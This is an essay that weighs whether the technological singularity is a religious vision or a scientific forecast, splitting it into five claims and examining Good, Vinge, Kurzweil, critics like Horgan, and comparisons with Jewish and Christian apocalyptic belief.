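# Is the Singularity a Religious Vision or a Scientific Forecast?

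## What is the singularity, and what would make it religious or scientific?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for people to predict. Most versions center on artificial intelligence (AI). In others, people become the smarter-than-human minds by connecting their brains to computers or by mind uploading, which means copying a mind from the brain into a computer. The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

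Critics, including the science writer John Horgan, call the singularity a religious vision, while defenders call it a forecast that is based on trends anyone can measure and that events will confirm or refute. The two sides often have different parts of the idea in mind, so it helps to examine those parts separately before judging the whole.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The core argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded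 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Most of this follows from the definition, but the explosion does not. A machine that beats every human engineer can presumably improve its own design, but it might improve it by a tenth, and its successor by only a hundredth, with later gains soon becoming negligible. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this from one round to the next. Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow, but did not argue for this.

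Good described the first ultraintelligent machine in more detail. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be a waste of effort, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and handle ordinary language with ease. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect its parts, and that it would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Machines now use large neural networks, learn partly by reinforcement and handle ordinary language, but they don't connect their parts by radio, and no ultraintelligent machine was built by the date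 he predicted.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted Good's idea of a runaway and added more ways it could start. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the brain directly. The first three routes depend heavily on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge expected success within thirty years mostly because of that trend. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

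Vinge's own contribution was an argument about the limits of prediction. He argued that people outpaced natural selection because they can try things out in their heads instead of waiting for generations to live and die. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would outpace people in turn, and past that point people would have to discard their models of how the world works. He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first. They had once set their wildest extrapolations millions of years ahead, but now they ran into "an opaque wall across the future" only a short way ahead.

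Kurzweil argues that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance helps produce the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He often measures this improvement by the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. From such trends he predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. People remain part of his version of the singularity, which Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, describes as a merger of human biology with technology, after which our descendants overcome disease, ageing and hunger.

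These accounts are less compatible than their shared vocabulary suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends unchanged past the arrival of superhuman minds. Good's account implies that progress should speed up sharply at that point, while Vinge's implies that no one today can predict its course from there.

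### One word for two futures

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who had studied the debate since 2009, looked for what the accounts had in common. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three features: superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the best humans; acceleration in some quantity, such as computing power or economic output; and discontinuity, a turning point in human history. He explains the discontinuity with the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. ("Careful" is a convenient word here, since it lets Eden leave out whatever does not fit.)

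Eden also found that writers use "singularity" for two different scenarios. In the first, machines become superintelligent, and writers often describe the result as a threat to human existence. In the second, people become superintelligent through intelligence amplification, which means using technology to strengthen human minds. Writers usually describe that future as a utopia, and Eden calls it "humanity's most magnificent transcendence". The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski had noticed the same ambiguity in 2013 when he reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays that Eden edited with James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. He wrote that some contributors believe in superhuman AI that accelerates explosively, and others in technology that turns human beings into "posthuman cyborgs".

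Eden blames this ambiguity for much of the confusion in the debate. It also affects the charge that the singularity is a religious idea. Comparisons with salvation apply much more clearly to the second scenario, in which people escape sickness and old age, than to the first, in which people may die out. Refuting the hope of living forever also does not address whether machines will become more intelligent than people.

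### Five claims

Two scenarios are still too few, because a single author often mixes them. Vinge did so in one essay. It is more useful to divide the idea into claims that can be true or false separately:

1. **Machines surpass people.** AI systems come to outdo the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.
2. **A feedback loop follows.** AI systems do the research that improves AI (recursive self-improvement), and each generation arrives faster than the last.
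3. **It happens by a stated date.**
4. **People gain immortality through it,** by mind uploading, by medicine or by merging with machines.
5. **The outcome is good.**

Claims 4 and 5 depend on claim 1, or on its counterpart for enhanced humans, because the singularity cannot make anyone immortal if it never happens. But proving claim 1 would not establish claims 4 and 5. Even if machines had been shown to surpass people in every science, it would still be unknown whether anyone can copy a mind, and whether the copy would be the same person.

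We can't assess claim 2 without knowing how fast machine intelligence is supposed to grow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) shows how much the speed could vary. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, which is already fast, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the first doubling takes only 7.5 months. After 17.9 months machine intelligence has reached a thousand times its starting level, and at the 18-month mark the curve shoots up to infinity. Both are feedback loops in some sense, but only Bostrom's looks like an explosion. Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, which is close to claim 1. But he rejects claim 2 because he sees too little evidence that such explosive growth would last.

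Others accept a different set of these claims. Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, wrote that it did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur and did not see it as its job to predict whether it would go well or badly. If the outcome were already settled, it reasoned, there would be no point in trying to change it. The institute thus accepted claims 1 and 2 without claim 3 or claim 5, and declined to promise the good outcome that critics tend to treat as central to the singularity.

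Good gave a date but left the outcome open. An economist had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or else might make it redundant. His hope was for the survival of the species, and he did not promise individuals longer lives.

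Vinge went further on immortality but had doubts about it. He wrote that it "would be achievable" in the best case, but that a mind that stayed the same size would after a few thousand years resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. To go on living, it would have to grow until it had little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. He was more pessimistic about claim 5 than his reputation suggests. He listed human extinction among the possibilities and added that it might not be the most frightening one. Of the three authors, only Kurzweil holds all five claims, and most people know his version.

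### Two ways to define religion

Eden reports that many critics view the singularity as a religious idea, but he does not say what would make an idea religious. Scholars usually define religion in one of two ways. Under the substantive definition, which goes by content, religion is a set of beliefs and practices concerning gods, spirits or some other supernatural order. Under the functional definition, it is whatever gives people's lives meaning, binds them into a community and offers them an answer to death.

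Judged by their content, claims 1 to 3 are not religious. Good wrote that "Man will construct the *deus ex machina* in his own image", which reverses the Book of Genesis, but his god would be made of circuits, and he worried about how much it would cost. Even claim 4 is not religious in content, provided that the immortality comes from engineering and breaks no law of nature.

The answer changes under the functional definition, which classifies how people use a belief, because people can use the same belief in different ways. Claim 4 is an answer to death, and Claim 5 gives history a direction and a happy end. If someone arranges their life around these claims and finds their friends among people who do the same, the singularity does for them much of what a church does for its members. It may not do this for an engineer who believes the same claims but rarely thinks about them.

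Both definitions have problems. The functional one is broad enough to include nationalism and revolutionary politics, which have also given people meaning, company and a cause that outlives them. The substantive one may be too narrow, because gods play little or no part in some schools of Buddhism. It also depends on what counts as supernatural, which is hard to decide in the case of Vinge's essay. He imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and near the end he quoted with approval the physicist Freeman Dyson, for whom God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension. For a reader who accepts Dyson's usage, a god can be made entirely of matter, and claim 1, taken far enough, becomes religious in content too.

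### What a scientific forecast needs

A scientific forecast can be wrong, but it needs a stated mechanism, measurable quantities, a date, and an outcome that would count against it. Good named a mechanism and a deadline, and the deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, so anyone can see that he was wrong about the timing. His failed forecast was still more scientific than a prophecy that no event could contradict.

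Vinge's essay does fairly well by this standard. The mechanism is better hardware, followed by minds that build better minds. The date is 2030 at the latest, so the forecast still has a few years to run. Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Some machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up", and progress would end.

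This test is only half satisfactory. The levelling off did not come on schedule. According to economic research that Thorstad cites, Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014. It held because firms kept adding labour and capital while the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. This is quite different from the self-propelling progress Vinge had in mind, and he had not said how the test should count growth that people sustain by spending ever more on it.

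Measurement is the harder problem, because Claims 1 and 2 are about intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Eden thinks that IQ scores would lose their meaning for minds far above the human range. He considers an alternative from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who would score any agent, animal or machine by how well it does across many environments, but the calculation depends on a measure of complexity that has proved hard, perhaps impossible, to establish. Thorstad questions the claim that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years. He asks what notion of intelligence could make that number true and still support the advocates' argument. A forecaster can avoid the problem by measuring something narrower, such as the length of the tasks a machine can finish, but must then argue that it is a good proxy for intelligence.

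Claims 1 to 3 can meet the standard if their proponents make the effort. Claim 4 could meet it for particular technologies with particular dates. It is harder for claim 5 to meet the standard because "good" needs a criterion before anyone can measure it. Vinge came close to ruling out such a criterion when he wrote that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". It is also odd to predict a happy outcome beyond a point defined by the impossibility of prediction. Kurzweil avoids this problem only by dropping most of the unpredictability.

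A belief can be religious in function and scientific in content. A woman with a fatal illness, for example, might put all her hope in a new drug. Her belief that it will work consoles her, gives structure to her days and perhaps brings her together with other patients. It is also a claim about a molecule, and a trial can test it. Her need for the drug to work is not evidence about whether it will.

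The way a person holds such a belief can spoil it, and Good's statistics help explain how. He was a Bayesian, someone who assigns each belief a probability and multiplies its odds up or down as evidence comes in. The technology site Gizmodo recounts that, although he disbelieved in God, he gave God's existence a small positive probability. Had he started from zero, no evidence could have changed his mind, not even God appearing in person, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Nor can evidence change the mind of someone who starts out completely certain, whether the belief is about God or the singularity.

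## Who called the singularity a religious vision, and what was their argument?

The best-known form of the charge is a joke, "the rapture of the nerds". It refers to the Rapture, which many evangelical Protestants, above all in the United States, expect shortly before the end of the world. They believe Christ will lift true believers off the earth to meet him in the air, the living ones without dying first, and everyone else will stay behind for a time of disasters. Williams (1999), in *On our way to the technorapture*, shows how familiar the idea was to Americans. Drivers had bumper stickers warning that their cars would be driverless when the Rapture came. In a poll from the 1980s, 39 percent of Americans agreed with the preachers Jerry Falwell and Pat Robertson that nuclear war was inevitable and that the Rapture would follow it. The joke is aimed at people who would laugh at those stickers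 but expect to leave their own bodies for a computer.

### Where the phrase came from

Most writers credit the joke about "the rapture of the nerds" to Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science-fiction novelist. The novelist Cory Doctorow did so in a column for the magazine Locus (2007), and the Los Angeles Review of Books, in *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*, names MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) as the first use. The novel's wording is slightly different. SF Encyclopedia says one of its characters calls it "the Rapture for nerds", and Shalizi (1999) quotes the same words in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a review of the book. By 2007 Doctorow was giving MacLeod's phrase as "the rapture of the nerds", and he and Charles Stross used that version as the title of their 2012 novel. A participant in an online discussion that year, The WELL's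 *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), said MacLeod had used the phrase "approximately".

The 1998 novel is the earliest documented use, but the comparison with religion is older. In December 1996 the Extropians were already arguing on their mailing list under the heading "Singularity-worship". They were an early group of transhumanists, people who think that humans can and should use technology to overcome their biological limits. By June 1999, according to Williams, Extropians were jokingly calling the changes they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, reported two months later that some enthusiasts had even agreed on a date for their "techno-rapture", 2035, give or take a few years. They may have got the joke from MacLeod, or he may have got it from people like them. Either way, the targets of the joke were soon telling it about themselves.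 (So were the drivers with the bumper stickers, so this doesn't prove that the Extropians held their beliefs lightly.)

MacLeod's own attitude is less clear than those who credit him with the phrase usually suggest. The Los Angeles Review of Books calls the phrase dismissive and ironic, but in the novel the nerds turn out to be right and get their Rapture. The text of a broadcast, *the rapture of the nerds* (2009), suggests he may have meant to mock the "rather breathless enthusiasm" for uploading. If so, the joke was about claim 4, immortality, from the start and has little bearing on whether machines will outdo people at mathematics.

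### From joke to accusation

In an article reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, Doctorow wrote that he still did not know whether the singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system, though it had "all the trappings of spirituality". He meant the promise that people who live correctly will last until they can shed their flesh and ascend. The comparison had some basis, because Kurzweil had just co-written a book on staying alive until technological immortality arrives.

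In his talk *dude you broke the future* (2018), Stross called transhumanism a "warmed-over Christian heresy" whose followers are mostly vehement atheists. He advised listeners to treat the AI singularity as a story and count the places where its tellers rely on a miracle to get to the next step. Some of these gaps are real. Good, for example, went from the first ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion without arguing for that step. But a missing step shows only that an argument is incomplete, not that it is religious, since many business plans have the same fault.

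Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, has made two objections that are easy to confuse. The technical one is that hardware keeps getting faster but software stays bad. *Neil Stephenson on the singularity* (apenwarr, 2012) quotes the novelist Neal Stephenson, who agreed with Lanier and added that without useful software the hardware is only a complicated space heater. That worry was reasonable when Stephenson expressed it in 2004, but it is much less convincing now that software can hold a conversation.

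In his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier also objected that the singularity is like the Rapture because the living can never verify either. This objection is fairly strong against uploading, since a perfect copy of a dead woman would insist that it was her whether or not she had survived. It fails against claims 1 to 3, because living people can see what machines do and whether they do it by the predicted date.

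Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, made the charge more rudely, telling *Fortune* magazine in 2007 that the singularity was "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people". Intelligent design is the doctrine that living things are too complex to have arisen without a designer, and its advocates present it as science. Kapor thought that a religious impulse also drove belief in the singularity, and that Kurzweil's many rising curves could not hide it. This is a claim about why people believe in the singularity, and it doesn't address whether the curves support the forecast. Kapor had also earlier taken the forecast seriously as a testable claim. In 2002 he bet Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation.

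### Horgan's argument

John Horgan gave the charge its fullest argument. He had written *The Undiscovered Mind*, a book about how the mind resists explanation, and in 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked him to write on consciousness for a special issue on the singularity. Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, restates the essay and replies to it. The argument has four steps:

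1. Scientists are far from cracking the neural code, the rules by which the electrical activity of brain cells becomes perceptions, memories and thoughts.
2. No one can copy a mind without knowing that code, so uploading has no scientific basis.
3. People believe in uploading anyway. Since the belief does not come from science, it must come from a yearning for transcendence, that is, for escape from the ordinary limits of human life, above all death.
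4. The singularity is therefore a religious vision and not a scientific one.

Horgan also supported step 2 by arguing that each psyche may be "fundamentally irreducible, unpredictable, inexplicable". If so, a general theory of brains would still not explain how to extract a particular person from a particular brain.

Step 1 was true in 2008, but Step 2 overstates what follows from it. As Messerly notes, Horgan allowed that cracking the code could lead to uploading, so he had described an unsolved scientific problem. Messerly concludes that technological immortality is science fiction for now but not pseudoscience. That seems right, though Kurzweil needs more, because something can be possible in principle for centuries without anyone having grounds to predict when it will happen.

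Step 3 of Horgan's argument assumes that a belief without scientific support must come from a yearning. Messerly objects that people can want things that turn out to be true, so the yearning isn't evidence against the belief. People also form false beliefs without any yearning, by extending a line on a graph too far or by trusting an expert outside his field. Horgan would have to rule out such errors before concluding that the motive was religious.

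The argument fails at its last step, which draws a conclusion about the singularity from a claim about uploading. Horgan made the connection explicit in his 2010 Scientific American column, *Singularity Schtick*, writing that all the predictions "entail superintelligence and immortality". But some predictions don't include immortality. Good promised no one a longer life, and the Singularity Institute would not promise even a good outcome. The editorial that introduced Horgan's 2008 essay also mentions versions of the singularity without everlasting life. Step 4 would be much easier to defend if it said that the hope of being uploaded soon was closer to faith than to science.

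The 2010 column is also hard to reconcile with step 3. Horgan had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which he calls a revival meeting for the faithful, and had found him "all too sincere". Now he wondered whether Kurzweil believed any of what he said or was merely selling books, lectures and health supplements. If Kurzweil had stopped believing, a yearning for transcendence couldn't explain why he kept promoting the Singularity. Horgan also didn't accept every argument on his own side. The physicist Jonathan Huebner had claimed that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure, and Horgan thought he sounded as kooky as Kurzweil.

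### Zorpette's complaint about the dates

Glenn Zorpette wrote *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editorial for IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special issue. He shared Horgan's contempt for uploading, but for a different reason. He objected most to believers predicting fabulous advances within a period "so conveniently short" that they could hope to live forever themselves. Zorpette wrote that someone obsessed with his own death will not care about a computer that becomes conscious in 400 years and wants it to happen within 25.

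Zorpette accepted most of what believers in the singularity say about the brain. He called it a very powerful and very odd computer, and thought that people would one day understand consciousness and eventually re-create it in a machine. He objected to the believers' timetable and to the motive he suspected behind it. Researchers can test that suspicion by comparing forecasters' ages with the dates they predict.

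He was less careful when he asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's belief that some people now alive will live indefinitely. His answer, "Because we all know it's wrong," would persuade only people who already agreed with him, though he went on to give reasons, including bad extrapolation and a flawed grasp of neuroscience.

One can also doubt the predicted dates without guessing at anyone's motives, as the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson does in *The Singularity Is Far*. He compares great scientific problems to mountains in fog. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but for most of the time they worked on it, even the greatest of them could not say anything useful about how far away a proof was. He adds that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong goal, and uploading may be such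 a case. His first point also applies to confident sceptics, since a goal whose distance cannot be judged may be quite near.

### Fifty million bytes

Kurzweil's answer to Horgan's first step was that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which takes up only about 50 million bytes once compressed. The Scientific American column quotes him calling this "a level of complexity we can handle".

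The human genome has about three billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, and the whole genome takes about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce it to 50 million bytes, less than many phone apps. Multiplying that by his factor of 100 million gives five million billion bytes, his estimate of how complex a finished brain appears.

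Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity, which had thwarted the hoped-for medical uses. He cited the reporter Nicholas Wade, who had written that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, geneticists were almost back to "square one" in looking for the roots of common disease. Drugs aimed at particular cancers and treatments for Alzheimer's disease had failed.

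Both men were partly right. Horgan's evidence shows that a short code can be extremely hard to understand, which is what matters for anyone hoping to reverse-engineer a brain from it, but it does not refute the figure of 50 million bytes. The genome is also short partly because it does not have to describe from scratch the living cell that reads it or the womb that grows the result. Horgan's verdict on medicine is somewhat dated, since British regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment, for two inherited blood disorders, in 2023.

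The size of the genome hardly matters for uploading, though. Identical twins start with almost the same genome but end up with different memories, which an upload would have to preserve, among other things. Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes covers the instructions for growing a brain. It doesn't include the changes that decades of experience make to the connections between cells, which form the person. His argument is better suited to building a machine that starts from a compact design and learns the rest.

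### Where brain decoding stands

Emulating a brain means running a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what the brain does. One of the first requirements is a map of the brain's wiring. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete map for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly map to build a simulation that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, although its model neurons were very simple. In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published its map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals.

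A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Even a map of it would not be enough, because a map doesn't fully show how strong each connection is, how the chemistry around it changes from moment to moment, or how the connection changes with learning. Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for decades and still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. As of October 2026, no one has emulated a human brain or come close to it.

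Decoding has worked better when the goal is narrower. In August 2025 a group at Stanford reported that implants in the motor cortex could pick up sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and with up to 74 percent accuracy. The software learned which patterns of activity went with which speech sounds in each volunteer. This could give people back their speech, but it is far from working out the rules by which a brain stores childhood memories.

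The first step in Horgan's argument still holds after eighteen years. His prediction that uploading would run into trouble has proved more accurate than Kurzweil's confident view that the brain would be manageable.

### Machines that did not need the code

Engineers built AI that can write programs and hold conversations without first cracking the neural code. They train a large language model by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and adjusting its internal connections after each mistake. AI does draw on the study of brains, since the artificial neuron goes back to a crude mathematical sketch of a nerve cell from 1943, and some training methods resemble the way animals learn from reward. These systems fit Kurzweil's argument about compact designs in one respect, because the program that trains a model is tiny compared with the trained model.

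Even if Horgan is entirely right about the brain, that doesn't count against claims 1 and 2, because only some of the routes that Vinge described in 1993 involve brains. The same distinction appears in the 2008 special issue. According to IEEE Spectrum, its contributors Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, both neuroscientists, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, were all confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but they doubted that uploading would come in time to save anyone then alive.

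In 2008, Horgan could understandably treat an argument against reverse-engineering the brain as an argument against AI, because Kurzweil himself expected that work to supply much of AI's software. AI has since advanced separately from efforts to reverse-engineer the brain.

### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the singularity often complain that critics attack the movement's manner and ignore its evidence. They were already on the defensive in 1996, when a member of the Extropians' list wrote during the "Singularity-worship" argument that there was no heaven and would be no Singularity, and that a better future would take critical thinking and hard work. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, took this as an accusation of idleness. He pointed to a guide to intelligence enhancement he had put online, and told his critics that if they expected the Singularity to solve every problem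 for them, that reflected more on them than on him. Messerly makes a more general version of the complaint, that Horgan discredits technological immortality by associating it with religious immortality.

The complaint fits Kapor best, since he dismissed Kurzweil's numbers by naming a motive. It is less fair to Zorpette, who sneered at the believers but also commissioned articles on economics, robotics and nanotechnology, mostly from people who had not taken a public position. It partly fits Horgan's Scientific American column. He calls the movement a cult and mentions courses that cost up to $25,000, but he also says his scepticism comes from comparing Kurzweil's claims with what is happening in science. His examples all come from genetics, medicine and neuroscience. He mentions AI only when listing the fields Kurzweil relies on, and gives no reason to think machines won't surpass people.

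## How closely does the singularity match Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief?

Horgan and Zorpette suspected a religious motive but said little about any actual religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books about AI in detail with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the belief that a corrupt world will soon end and a perfect one will replace it. Most of his modern examples come from Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose book *Mind Children* (1988) proposed that people transfer their minds into machines.

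*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) also stresses the belief that God has already settled the outcome. Geraci finds the same structure in Moravec and Kurzweil. His ancient sources include 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, Jewish works written in the decades after Roman soldiers destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, and the Book of Revelation, a Christian work from about the same period.

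### Ancient and modern passages

In 4 Ezra, Ezra asks an angel why God has handed Israel over to godless nations. He also complains that people pass from the world like locusts and that their life is a mist. Moravec also complains about death, but in a computer scientist's terms, calling the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" its worst aspect. Kurzweil is impatient with how slowly the brain processes information. But Ezra's people had lost a war and their conquerors were thriving, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil want to escape the limits of biology rather than an oppressor.

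In Revelation, John sees a new heaven and a new earth, where there is "no more death, neither sorrow, nor crying". Moravec imagines robots spreading across the universe and leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". The order of events is also similar. Revelation has Christ reign for a thousand years before the new creation, and in 4 Ezra the Messiah reigns for four hundred years before the judgment. Moravec likewise expects people to enjoy a "comfortable tribalism", rather like life in the Garden of Eden, before they upload their minds.

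The closest match concerns bodies. In 2 Baruch, the earth gives back the dead looking just as they did, so that the living will recognise them. The righteous then become like angels and are "changed into every form they desire". Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that people will still have bodies, but these will become "morphable projections of our intelligence". He and Moravec also expect computers to bring back the dead as near-perfect simulations. They think a person is a pattern in the brain, so a sufficiently accurate replica would be as good as the original.

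Apocalyptic writers and Kurzweil both treat the outcome as fixed. An angel tells Ezra that God has weighed the age and numbered its times, and will not act until the measure is full. Kurzweil writes that intelligence will saturate the universe and that this is the universe's "destiny". This resemblance is easy to overstate, since astronomers also treat the date of the next eclipse as settled. Kurzweil derives his outcome from the law of accelerating returns, which is a claim about the world and could be false. His confidence that the process leads somewhere good is what sounds apocalyptic.

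Some heads of AI companies now express the same confidence, though more cautiously than any angel in 4 Ezra does. In the Social Science Research Council's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who writes that humanity was already heading for the good future he describes and that AI just "gets us there more quickly". He adds that it will bring democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least statistically".

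Geraci's case covers a fairly small set of popular books, and he notes that even some of their authors disagree. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. He accepts that robotics research does not depend on such promises.

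### The Rapture with a timetable

*The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) compares Kurzweil with popular evangelical writers of his own time, above all Hal Lindsey. *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), which Lindsey wrote with Carole Carlson, cites Jesus's saying that "this generation" would not pass away before the end came. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948. He counted a generation as about forty years, which put the end around 1988.

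Lindsey also predicted the order of events. After the Rapture come seven years of Tribulation, Christ's thousand-year reign, and a last revolt. Christ then takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward and rearranges matter and energy to compute as well as possible. Cole-Turner concludes that both men expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

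This strengthens Geraci's case by adding the timetable, which is where Kurzweil most resembles a preacher. Cole-Turner also notes that the first Christians expected the general resurrection within a few decades of Jesus's own. When it didn't come, they kept their faith and changed their expectations. Cole-Turner leaves open whether believers in the singularity will do the same if their timetable fails.

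Cole-Turner's parallel with the Rapture is weaker. It rests on a speculation by the futurist John Smart that advanced civilisations fill their region of space with intelligence and then leave for a new universe of their own making. Kurzweil discusses this idea when trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens, and the civilisations that leave would be alien ones.

Cole-Turner points out several differences between the Christian accounts and Kurzweil's. Lindsey thinks technology only makes matters worse and that God alone can rescue the world, while Kurzweil expects technology to rescue it. In the Christian accounts God is there from the beginning, but Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears at the end, "as much an effect as a cause". The accounts differ less over human effort than they seem to, since people also drop out of Kurzweil's story once superhuman minds take over.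 They also differ over the body. Cole-Turner quotes Catholic teaching, going back to a council of 1215, that the dead will rise "with their own bodies which they now bear", whereas someone who uploaded their mind would leave that body behind.

### Fedorov, Teilhard and the faith in progress

In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), a historian of Jewish thought, examines transhumanism as a whole. She argues that it adopts religious aims, such as immortality, and credits technology with the power to save. She considers the use of drugs, gene therapies and implants to make people healthier and cleverer "straightforwardly secular". She finds the religious themes among those who hope to live forever in computers, as in claim 4.

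Her list of what transhumanism shares with traditional religion is less convincing, because it would also fit secular institutions such as most health ministries. The list includes the pursuit of human improvement, the wish to end poverty and sickness, and the belief that the future will be better than the past.

Her history is more useful, because it traces ideas to particular people. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox thinker, taught that God had assigned people the task of raising the dead and regulating the universe by scientific means, and that all humanity should unite to carry it out. Fedorov inspired several leading scientists of the Russian space programme, and the Russian Transhumanist Association, founded in 2003, adopted his view in its declaration. His case makes it hard to separate divine from technological resurrection, since he believed in both at once.

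Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, held that evolution had surrounded the earth with a sphere of mind. He believed this sphere would eventually draw together into a collective consciousness, which he called the Omega Point. Tirosh-Samuelson notes how similar his ideas are to those of the biologist Julian Huxley, whom she credits with coining "transhumanism" in 1957. Huxley wanted people to take charge of their own evolution. He had published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927.

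Other forerunners of the singularity idea were secular. J. D. Bernal, a British scientist who expected a "mechanical man" to break with organic evolution, was a lifelong Communist. Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion, covers this history at greater length in *Virtual Immortality* (2021). He gives weight to the Enlightenment's belief in progress and to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as well as to religious thinkers like Fedorov and Teilhard.

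None of this proves that Kurzweil got his ideas from any of them. Tirosh-Samuelson concedes that he may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology. Kurzweil has speculated about using technology to resurrect his father, and she observes that he was born a Jew and that the resurrection of the dead is a central belief of rabbinic Judaism. But his parents raised him in a Unitarian church, which does not require belief in resurrection.

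### What does not match

The most obvious mismatch is that no god brings about the singularity. Geraci and Tirosh-Samuelson reply that evolution has taken God's place. Kurzweil encourages this reading when he calls his project a "spiritual quest" and writes about the need for a new religion. Evolution can fill God's role in the story, but a believer would notice the difference, because evolution doesn't make promises or hear prayers.

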